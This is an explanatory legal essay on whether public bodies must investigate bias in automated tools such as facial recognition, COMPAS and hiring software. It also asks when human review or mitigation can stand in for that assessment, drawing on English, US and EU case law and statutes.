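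A harder case would be a new kind of algorithm with no record of bias in similar systems. Jain could at least say that bias was a common feature of facial recognition. Maxwell and Tomlinson think that courts might demand less where the apparent risk is lower, but that the purpose of the duty arguably favours the strict approach. The strict approach seems right to me only if the effort of the inquiry is small compared with the harm it might reveal.

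The force could not excuse itself by calling its use of the cameras a trial. The judges thought it, if anything, more important to gather information before or during a trial. This makes sense because an organisation runs a trial to learn, and can still change its plans easily.

The judges declared that the force had not complied with the equality duty before or during its use of facial recognition, and made similar declarations about privacy and data protection. They did not order the force to stop using the technology, and the parties had agreed that a declaration was the only remedy required. The ruling has little direct effect on private companies, which must not discriminate but generally have no equality duty of this kind.

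### Thompson and Carlo

More than five years passed before the courts next discussed public bodies' use of AI in decisions, according to *AI and Policing* on the legal blog Panopticon. The new case was *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. In April 2026, Holgate and Farbey (2026) upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition.

One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, is a Black community worker. In February 2024, the software matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers near London Bridge station doubted that Thompson was the man they wanted, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. The officers' doubts were correct, but the human check did not prevent the stop. Thompson settled his claim about the incident, and the case continued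 as a challenge to the revised policy the force adopted in September 2024.

Thompson brought the case with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras. Bridges had won partly on that ground. Holgate and Farbey disagreed with the claimants, because the new policy limited the cameras to defined uses and set criteria for watchlists and locations. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate.

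The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that they also did not bring a challenge under the equality duty. Their lawyer suggested that the police might use the cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges found the risk "no more than faintly asserted". Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls this a missed opportunity. The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail Article 8's requirement that an interference be in accordance with the law, so a claimant with better evidence might also raise bias under Article 8.

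The case therefore does not change the ruling on the human check. The problem of missing data also remains, because the Metropolitan Police's system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it doesn't match. The force's watchlists in 2023 and 2024 held roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names, many times more than the South Wales watchlists did. All else equal, a passer-by is more likely to resemble somebody on a longer list.

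Page reported in May 2026 that Thompson intended to appeal, and Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* supports him. An appeal on the same grounds would concern officers' discretion, so even if he won, *Bridges* would still require the police to look for bias.

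## Duties about process and duties about outcome in administrative law

Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers. It contains many duties about how those bodies make decisions and many about the results. For example, judges found that South Wales Police had breached a duty about how it decided to use its cameras, but that the cameras' effect on Edward Bridges was proportionate.

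### Why judges leave the merits to officials

Anyone affected by a public body's decision can ask a court to review whether it was lawful. The judge normally asks whether the body had the power to decide, treated people fairly and considered the right things. The body itself decides which choice is best, a question lawyers call the merits.

Parliament gave the decision to a minister, a council or a head teacher, and a judge who made it for them would be taking over their job. Officials also tend to know more about schools or benefits than a judge can learn in a short hearing. Judges do step in when a decision is so bad that no sensible authority would have made it, but few decisions are that bad.

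A judge reviewing the hypothetical benefits agency could therefore ask whether officials knew how many claimants were wrongly flagged, but would not say how many were too many.

### The duty to become informed

The leading English case on what officials must find out is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. In May 1976 the Conservatives took control of the council in Tameside, near Manchester, after promising to save its five grammar schools, which choose pupils by ability. The previous Labour council had planned to abolish them that September. The education secretary, who opposed selection, could overrule the new council only if he was satisfied it was acting unreasonably. On 11 June he said he was satisfied of this, because changing plans so late would disrupt the schools, and ordered the council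 to carry out the old plan.

The judges ruled for the council. The minister had cited teaching appointments, building work and course planning, but those objections failed in court. His remaining objection was the difficulty of choosing pupils for 240 grammar school places by September while teachers' unions threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock saw no sign that the minister had considered whether head teachers would keep refusing to cooperate once he had let the council go ahead.

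Lord Diplock said, in a sentence lawyers still quote, that the court had to decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". He declined to speculate about how the minister would have answered the right question, because it was enough that the minister had not asked it.

The Tameside duty applies to public decisions generally, not only to those that affect equality, and it plausibly extends to safeguards. If the benefits agency deploys its tool because it expects caseworkers to correct the tool's mistakes, the share of mistakes they correct is relevant information. An agency that never asked for that figure would be open to challenge.

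The duty is not very demanding, though. In 2014 the High Court rejected a claim that the justice secretary should have consulted more widely about where to rebury Richard III, because a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough to decide. The judges in *Bridges* were stricter, but they were applying the equality duty.

### Human rights claims and the result

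In September 2002 Shabina Begum, aged 13, arrived at Denbigh High School in Luton wearing a jilbab, a long loose dress that she believed her religion required. The school's uniform allowed a headscarf and a shalwar kameez (a tunic and trousers) but not a jilbab, so the school told her to go home and change. She stayed away for about two years and sued under Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to manifest one's religion.

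The Court of Appeal ruled for her because the school had reasoned in the wrong way. It said the school should have worked through a series of legal questions, starting with whether she had a right under Article 9 and ending with whether the school could justify interfering with it. The court accepted that the school might ask them all and still lawfully keep the same uniform.

The House of Lords (2006) reversed that decision. Lord Bingham pointed out that the European Court of Human Rights considers whether a person's rights have been violated, and counsel had shown him no case in which it found a violation merely because an authority had failed to reason in this structured way. British judges therefore had to decide for themselves whether the school's rule was proportionate. Lord Hoffmann made the same point: "What matters is the result". Lord Bingham also thought the Court of Appeal was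 asking too much of head teachers and that its approach would create "a new formalism".

The school had consulted parents, pupils, staff and the imams of three local mosques about the uniform, so the case doesn't show what happens to an authority that gives no thought to people's rights.

In *Belfast City Council v Miss Behavin' Ltd* (2007), the council had refused to license a sex shop. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal overturned the refusal because the councillors had not considered the company's rights to free expression and property, but the House of Lords restored it. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the refusal's lawfulness under human rights law depended on whether it violated those rights, regardless of how much the councillors knew about them.

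Good reasoning still helps an authority in a human rights claim, because it is evidence about the result. Lord Bingham said that a challenger will find it harder to succeed if the authority has conscientiously considered everyone's rights, and Lord Hoffmann said much the same. In such a claim, a bias audit might persuade a judge that a tool is proportionate, but the agency doesn't lose merely because it has no audit.

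An agency can therefore meet a process duty and breach an outcome duty with the same tool, or the reverse. An agency whose unaudited tool happens to be fair has breached a duty to investigate but may have satisfied a duty not to discriminate. Another agency might measure rates of 1% and 4%, consider them carefully and deploy the tool anyway. It may have fulfilled its duty to investigate, but it could still lose a discrimination claim if it can't justify the gap. Its caseworkers would be relevant to that claim because they reduce the number of people who lose a payment.

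### Reasons and studies in American law

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The classic example is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned the road safety agency's 1981 decision to scrap a rule requiring cars to have either air bags or automatic seat belts. The agency expected manufacturers to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that people could detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives.

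The Supreme Court held that the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require air bags. An agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice, and it acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important aspect of the problem. The justices did not order a different result, such as requiring air bags, but the duty to give reasons contributed to one. In 1984, the government brought back the requirement for automatic protection, which would lapse if enough states made people wear seat belts.

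An agency also can't defend a decision with reasons it thinks of later. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It based its order on principles that courts had developed for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those principles didn't support the order, and refused to consider whether other reasons might. The Commission then reached the same result by relying on its own expertise and the purposes of the statute, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

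Under the *Chenery* rule, an American agency that tested its fraud tool only after being sued could not use the results to justify its original decision, though it could use them to make a new one. The English judges reacted similarly to the assurances about training data that South Wales Police obtained in response to Bridges's lawsuit.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) imposes perhaps the purest process duty in American law. It requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court said the Act forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so after a proper study the agency could have allowed the resort even if all the deer would be lost.

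In 2025 the Court made this duty harder to enforce. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. Howe reports in *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review* that the government's study ran to more than 3,600 pages. A lower court still found the study inadequate because its analysis of the effects of drilling and refining the oil was not thorough enough. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on how far a study should go.

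The three liberal justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. They reasoned that the board that approved the railway had no legal power to reject it over what the trains would carry, so more facts about drilling could not lawfully have changed its decision. This resembles the earlier view that evidence is worth gathering only if it could affect what you do. The benefits agency could not use that argument to avoid an audit, because it can respond to the findings by retraining its tool or no longer using it.

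Lawyers disagree about how much *Seven County* changed the law. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, say the Court narrowed what agencies must study. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) calls the result a modest expansion of older rules and argues that agencies must still consider all the relevant factors and explain their decisions reasonably. On that reading, *Seven County* doesn't exempt agencies from *State Farm*.

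### When the decision would have been the same anyway

The result also matters when a court decides what to do about a breach. English judges used to withhold a remedy only if a lawful process would inevitably have produced the same decision. Since 2015, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has required the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the breach. The court can still grant one for reasons of exceptional public interest.

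This requires judges to work out what an official would have decided, which Lord Diplock declined to do in *Tameside*. In a 2020 case about expanding Heathrow airport, the Court of Appeal warned judges applying the section not to stray into assessing the merits of the decision.

At the remedy stage, an agency that had breached its duty to investigate could reuse the failsafe argument that failed in *Bridges*. It could say that it would have deployed the tool whatever an investigation found, because its caseworkers clear 95% of wrong flags. The caseworkers' checks would not make the breach lawful, but they could affect whether the claimant gets a remedy. To succeed, the agency would need evidence for the 95% figure. It would also have to persuade the judge that no plausible audit result would have changed its mind, which is hard without knowing what an audit would have found.

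American courts have a similar rule. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to consider whether an error did harm, and in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a case about veterans' benefits, the Supreme Court said that the person challenging a decision normally has to show that the error was harmful. This is in tension with *Chenery*, because a court that refuses to consider an agency's new reasons may send a case back only for the agency to make the same decision again. In 1969 four justices declined to send a case back where the agency's answer was certain, because judicial review should not become a "ping-pong game". Similarly, under *Seven County*, a flawed environmental study need not undo an approval unless there is reason to believe that a better study might have led the agency to refuse.

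### Which justification survives

The judges in *Bridges* justified process duties by saying that good processes tend to produce better decisions and make authorities accountable. A better process could not have improved a decision that was bound to come out the same. The aim of better decisions can still justify a general duty, because officials have to choose whether to investigate before anyone knows whether investigating will matter.

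Suppose 100 agencies skip their bias audits, and audits would have led ten of them to fix their tools. Nobody can tell which ten, so each agency can argue that there is a 90% chance an audit would have changed nothing. If judges treat 90% as "highly likely", claimants get no remedy against any of the 100, including those ten. Other agencies will notice that they can skip the audit too. The statute gives no percentage, and the odds in real cases should be less favourable to agencies because people with some evidence of bias are more likely to sue. But a rule that looks reasonable in each case can still remove much of the incentive to investigate.

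The problem is worse because the wording refers to the outcome for the claimant. A claimant whom a caseworker cleared within a day might get no remedy, even if an audit would have prevented hundreds of other people from being wrongly flagged.

Accountability doesn't depend on the outcome. A claimant who learns why the agency flagged her, and what it knew about its error rates, can challenge its reasons or complain to her MP even if she would have been flagged anyway. That benefit may be too small to justify making the decision again, which is a good argument against cancelling the decision but a weaker one against declaring that the agency broke the law, the remedy in *Bridges*. Section 31(2A) applies to both remedies, and if an agency relies on it early enough and the judge agrees, the case may never reach a full hearing.

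### Paperwork and delay

Critics say that process duties make public bodies produce documents instead of better decisions. In *Seven County*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained that strict courts had blocked or slowed many projects and led agencies that fear lawsuits to write longer and longer studies. As a result, he said, fewer projects are built, and the ones that are built cost more. Lord Bingham worried similarly that a head teacher might have to hire a lawyer before deciding a question about school uniform. In both cases, officials may write to satisfy a future judge and learn little from doing so.

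Columbia Law School replies that lawsuits are rare. It cites research by John Ruple and Kayla Race, who found that people challenged only about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court between 2001 and 2013, and notes that agencies win most such cases. This is a good answer to the claim that courts block many projects, but it doesn't settle whether the fear of lawsuits makes studies longer, because agencies that write 3,600 pages to avoid being sued would also be sued rarely.

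A legislature can limit the paperwork without abolishing the duty. In 2023 Congress limited most environmental impact statements to 150 pages, not counting appendices, and set a two-year deadline. English law has a looser limit, because both *Tameside* and the equality duty require only reasonable steps. For the benefits agency, a bias audit should be much less work than predicting a railway's environmental effects.

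### What private developers owe

Most of these duties bind only public bodies. The Human Rights Act, the equality duty and English judicial review, including the Tameside duty, apply to people exercising public functions, so a private company can fall under them when it carries out such functions for the state. The Administrative Procedure Act and NEPA bind federal agencies. A company that develops and sells a chatbot to the public has no general duty to give reasons for releasing it or to study its effects on different groups.

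Under other laws, the company's liability depends mainly on results. British businesses must not discriminate against their customers or staff, whether or not they have looked for bias. Somebody who sues a company for negligence generally has to show that its carelessness caused harm, so a developer that never tested its chatbot but harmed nobody would not be liable. Similarly, a court may refuse a remedy against a public body if its failure to investigate made no difference. But some statutes make private companies investigate in advance. Data protection law, for instance, requires an impact assessment before certain risky uses of personal data.

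Administrative law also affects companies through the public bodies they deal with. A developer that refuses to let a police force test its software doesn't itself breach the equality duty, but it may lose the sale. When a private project needs a federal permit, the agency has to make sure somebody studies the project's effects, even though NEPA places no duty on the company.

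## When mitigation or human involvement removes a duty to assess

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) usually makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects in depth, but agencies can avoid most of that work by committing to keep the effects small. EU law on protected habitats forbids this. Similarly, some laws that apply to AI drop the duty to assess once a person has enough say in the decision, while others require both human involvement and an assessment.

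### A smaller study in exchange for mitigation

Under NEPA, an agency must write a full environmental impact statement if a project will have a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the environment. If the agency expects no such effect, or doesn't know, it normally writes a shorter environmental assessment, which Congress limited to 75 pages in 2023. If the assessment reveals no significant effect, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact" and can go ahead.

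Suppose an agency plans a road that would wash silt into a stream. It can add drains to catch the silt and then find that the road has no significant effect. Lawyers call this a mitigated finding. The reasoning is that NEPA concerns the effects of what the agency will actually do, and nobody is proposing to build the road without the drains. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Cabinet Mountains Wilderness v. Peterson* (1982), a case about mineral drilling in grizzly bear country, and held that an agency needs no impact statement if measures added beforehand completely compensate for the harm.

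This arrangement may even protect the environment better than a full study would. An agency has to promise to reduce the harm to get a mitigated finding, but it can complete a full study and still choose the harmful option, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Methow Valley*.

A mitigated finding is sound only if the agency keeps its promise to mitigate. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) points out that agencies often use these findings but don't always carry out the measures. Even when they do, they may not monitor whether the measures work, or may keep the results from the public. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011), guidance from the White House office that oversees NEPA, tried to fix this by telling agencies to write their commitments into the decision, to rely only on measures they had the legal authority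 and money to carry out, and to monitor the results.

The Council on Environmental Quality's guidance, *Memorandum for Heads of Federal Departments and Agencies*, is now officially listed as withdrawn. In April 2025 the Council also rescinded its NEPA regulations, which had applied to every federal agency since 1978. Mitigated findings remain available because the statute still requires a full statement only for significant effects, the court rulings still stand, and several departments kept these findings in their 2025 procedures. But agencies no longer share monitoring rules, and after *Seven County* judges will probably question their findings less.

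### The pearl mussels of the River Nore

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took the opposite approach in a case involving Coillte, a forestry company owned by the Irish state, which wanted to lay a cable connecting a wind farm to the electricity grid. The work could have released silt into the River Nore, home to a subspecies of freshwater pearl mussel. About 300 adults remained, down from as many as 20,000 in 1991. The mussels live for 70 to 100 years but had reportedly not reproduced since 1970, because silt on the riverbed starves their young of oxygen.

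The EU's Habitats Directive requires an "appropriate assessment" of any project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site. Coillte hired consultants to determine whether the cable needed one, a step called screening. They found that silt could reach the water without protective measures. Coillte, judging its own project, then decided that the cable needed no assessment because of its distance from the protected sites and the protective measures in its design. The Irish court that referred the case noted that these measures were less strict than the ones the wind farm's planning permission required.

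In the CJEU's *People Over Wind, Peter Sweetman v Coillte Teoranta* (2018), the judges held that nobody may count such measures at the screening stage. They reasoned as follows:

1. A project needs an assessment if objective information cannot exclude a significant effect. A developer who relies on protective measures has already accepted that the project is likely to have one.
2. Whether the measures will work requires a "full and precise analysis", which is the purpose of the assessment.
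3. If developers could count the measures earlier, they could get around the assessment.
4. Members of the public have a right to take part in the procedure for authorising such a project.

English planning lawyers criticised the ruling. Cornerstone Barristers' *Mitigation measures must be IGNORED when carrying out screening assessments* (2018) pointed out that it contradicted judgments of the High Court, the Court of Appeal and the UK Supreme Court. Local Government Lawyer's *The ECJ on Habitats Regulations Assessments* defended the earlier English practice of counting mitigation, which a 2008 case had approved, as "commonplace common sense". *Screening and mitigation measures*, from the same publication, objected that the claim that the analysis belongs in the assessment is "not really a reason, but a statement supporting the judgment".

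The first step is also disputable because it treats the cable without its protective measures as the real project, which is what the two sides disagreed about. An American judge would start from the cable with those measures and might find no significant effect.

The third step is much stronger, because the two stages require different levels of proof. An assessment must remove all reasonable scientific doubt about harm to the site, whereas Coillte's decision rested on a recommendation from its programme manager. A developer who can choose between those standards will choose the easier one. With only 300 ageing mussels left, a mistake could be permanent.

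The ban has limits. In *Eco Advocacy* (2023), a case about a housing development, the CJEU let developers count standard features of such projects, regardless of their effect on the protected site. The EU's general directive on environmental impact assessment, which covers many projects outside protected sites, is less strict than the rules for those sites. It lets developers cite measures that would avoid significant effects when they ask to be excused from an assessment.

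### A fair total after an unfair test

Employers have also argued that a fair final result makes up for an unfair step in the process. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) involved four Black employees of a state welfare department who had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. They had to pass a written test to keep the job, and all four failed. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%). The Black pass rate was 68% of the white rate. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, which is known as the four-fifths rule.

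About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the people who had passed, 11 of them Black. It promoted 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and it argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects "any individual" from being deprived of opportunities because of race, and the 22 Black candidates who failed gained nothing when the state promoted 11 others. The state could still defend the test by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

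Justice Lewis Powell dissented. He argued that because the four employees had used figures about a group to prove their case, the state should be free to answer with figures about the same group. He has a point, since nobody can show a disparate impact on one person. But the promotion figures show only that the state was generous to other people afterwards, whereas the pass rates show which step excluded people.

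The state's correction failed because it helped only people who had already passed the test. The benefits agency's caseworkers are better placed to correct errors, because they read the files of the people the tool has wrongly flagged. The agency would be in Connecticut's position if it wrongly stopped payments to some people in group B and compensated by approving other group B claims more readily.

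The ruling still protects individuals who sue, but the federal government may not help them. Even in 1982, federal agencies usually didn't act against an employer whose overall results were balanced. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give low priority to all disparate-impact cases.

### Warnings in place of a validation study

Wisconsin's highest court had to decide what to do when, unlike in *Teal*, nobody had measured the flaw. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending by comparing a defendant with data on similar people. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how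 severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge nonetheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check the scores, because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. Wisconsin had also never completed a study of the tool's accuracy for the state's own population. New York had studied its version and found the accuracy satisfactory.

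In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices upheld the sentence. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, they held, as long as it is not the determinative factor, and this judge had given other reasons and said the sentence would have been the same without it. They also noted that Loomis could check the answers about his criminal record that went into the scores. For future cases, they ordered that any report containing a score must carry four warnings:

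- The company has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors.
- Nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.

A judge's discretion helps give each defendant an individual sentence, a right Loomis also relied on, but it does less for accuracy. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority defendants doesn't learn by how much, so cannot tell whether a score of eight should be a seven or a four. A validation study could estimate the error.

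The limit on how judges use the score is also hard to enforce, because the main evidence of why a judge chose a sentence is the judge's own explanation. South Wales Police would have fared better under the Wisconsin court's approach, since they also had a human decision-maker and lacked a study. But the equality duty required the police to investigate bias, whereas Loomis relied on a right to due process, which the Wisconsin justices read as requiring no such investigation.

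### New York City's audit law

In New York City, human involvement helps determine which tools need an audit. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, but the law sets no minimum. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so if 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8.

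New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit only for automated employment tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that screens out applicants in one of these ways must still have the tool audited, even if a manager makes the final choice.

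Two employers might use the same hiring tool. One gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each, so the tool needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, so no audit is needed. The tool is equally biased at both companies, and no one has shown that the second company's interviewers correct the bias. The weights also may not reflect the tool's real influence. If nearly all candidates do equally well in the interview and the work sample, the score will determine who gets the job whatever its official weight.

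For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Of 26 employers who answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law.

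The published audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while the fine for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

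The city did little to correct this. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". City officials reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate, which could show how much employers actually rely on a tool's score.

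Even an employer that accepts the duty has some choice in what to measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole process around it. After *Teal*, an employer could publish a balanced ratio for its whole hiring process and still lose a lawsuit over the tool.

Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026 Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it. Because the prohibition covers outcomes, an employer there can't defend a discriminatory tool by saying that nobody required an audit.

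### Minor tools and high-risk tools in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives both answers to the substitution question. It lists uses of AI that are normally high-risk, such as hiring and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the developer, remove a system from that category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

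- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating things such as their behaviour or economic situation, always remains high-risk.

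These exemptions are for systems that have little influence to begin with. A powerful system doesn't qualify just because a person confirms its output. The benefits agency's tool chooses which claimants face an investigation and very probably profiles them, so the caseworkers' involvement would not make it exempt.

A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. Like Coillte, the provider decides for itself whether the duty applies, but outsiders can at least find out that it has claimed an exemption, which they cannot do in New York.

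The duties are cumulative for systems that stay in the high-risk category. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, test the system and, where technically feasible, remove or reduce risks through design before turning to other controls. Article 10 requires it to examine its data for possible bias. Article 14 requires it to build the system so that people can oversee it, override it and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Article 27 requires certain organisations that use such systems, including public bodies, lenders that score borrowers, and life and health insurers, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must describe the human oversight, so having that oversight does not exempt an organisation from the assessment.

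For facial recognition, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though a national law can exempt the police. The provider must still examine the system's data for bias. The Act therefore provides for both human confirmation and a bias examination in a case like that of South Wales Police.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

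### Two articles of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already covers many of the same systems. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where the person consents. An organisation that puts a person in charge of the decision falls outside the article.

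Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights. One of its examples is extensive automated profiling on which an organisation bases decisions with legal effects. That example does not include the word "solely", so the benefits agency would still need an assessment even though its caseworkers' involvement could take its decisions outside Article 22. The agency would list that involvement in the assessment as a measure that reduces the risk, and would have to consult the data protection regulator if the risk remained high.

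The difference makes sense because the two articles deal with different problems. Article 22 is about people losing their income or a loan without anyone considering their case, and a caseworker who really considers it solves that problem. Article 35 is about risks that the organisation may not yet understand.

The caseworker does have to decide something. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU considered a German company that calculates credit scores for banks and argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The court had the same concern about circumvention in the mussel case. British law has since explicitly defined a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

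### Conditions for substitution

No statute sets out when a safeguard may replace an inquiry, but these rules and cases imply some conditions:

1. **The duty depends on the likely harm or on the tool's influence.** NEPA and Article 6(3) of the AI Act work this way, so a safeguard can bring a project below the threshold. The equality duty in *Bridges* is a duty to find out, and no safeguard can discharge it.
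2. **Somebody has examined the safeguard.** An American agency still writes an environmental assessment before it makes a mitigated finding. In *Loomis*, nobody had tested whether judges could correct the scores.
3. **The safeguard is a commitment that others can enforce.** Coillte wanted credit for measures weaker than those it already had to take elsewhere on the same wind farm.
4. **It reaches the people who would otherwise be harmed.** Connecticut's promotions did not.
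5. **The organisation leaves a record of its choice.** Without one, as in New York, regulators can't tell who is relying on the exemption.
6. **A mistake would be reversible.** This is the least certain of the six, but it would explain why EU law is stricter about protected habitats than about ordinary building projects.

The listed conditions make an exemption defensible, but not every legislature has required all of them. New York's law allows substitution without meeting the second, third or fifth, and its record is a fair argument for the conditions. The strongest argument against them is cost, since a small employer might find it cheaper to pay for the audit than to prove that its interviewers correct a tool's mistakes.

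In Britain, the benefits agency would fail the first condition because it owes the equality duty. Another country might require bias audits only where a tool was likely to cause significant harm. There, the agency could publicly state that it relies on its caseworkers, who reach the people the tool wrongly flags, and commit to keeping enough of them. It would still have to show that the remaining harm was insignificant in each group, which would mean doing most of the bias audit it hoped to skip.

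## What human reviewers, monitors and filters catch

South Wales Police did not know whether their facial recognition software was biased. By 2024, British police knew that another system was biased, and they kept using it because officers review its results. Whether that was reasonable depends on how many of the system's mistakes the officers catch.

### The Police National Database test

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people taken after their arrest. An officer who has an image of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, can search these photographs for similar faces. The software, made by Cognitec, gives each photograph a similarity score and returns a list of the best candidates. Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month.

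The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software commissioned by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search a database of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914 searches it did not, so any match was false. The false positive rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one face scoring above the match threshold.

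At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. Among Black volunteers, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rates depend heavily on the threshold:

| Match threshold | False positives, Black | False positives, Asian | False positives, white | Correct matches found, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 99.8% |
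| 0.75 | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, dividing 5.5% by 0.04% gives a ratio of about 138. This ratio is highly uncertain because the standard error of the rate for white people is as large as the rate itself, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio is only 4.4, although the software makes far more mistakes in every group.

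The rates in real police work may be quite different. The real database is about 100 times larger, so a search has more chances to find a lookalike. CCTV images are often of lower quality than the volunteers' photographs. The test database also contained equal numbers of Black, Asian and white people, and the real one presumably does not.

A false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the search image. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests, at a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top false matches.

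### A higher threshold, for a month

The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament in a written answer, *Police* (2026), that the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024 and that its ministers learned of the bias that October.

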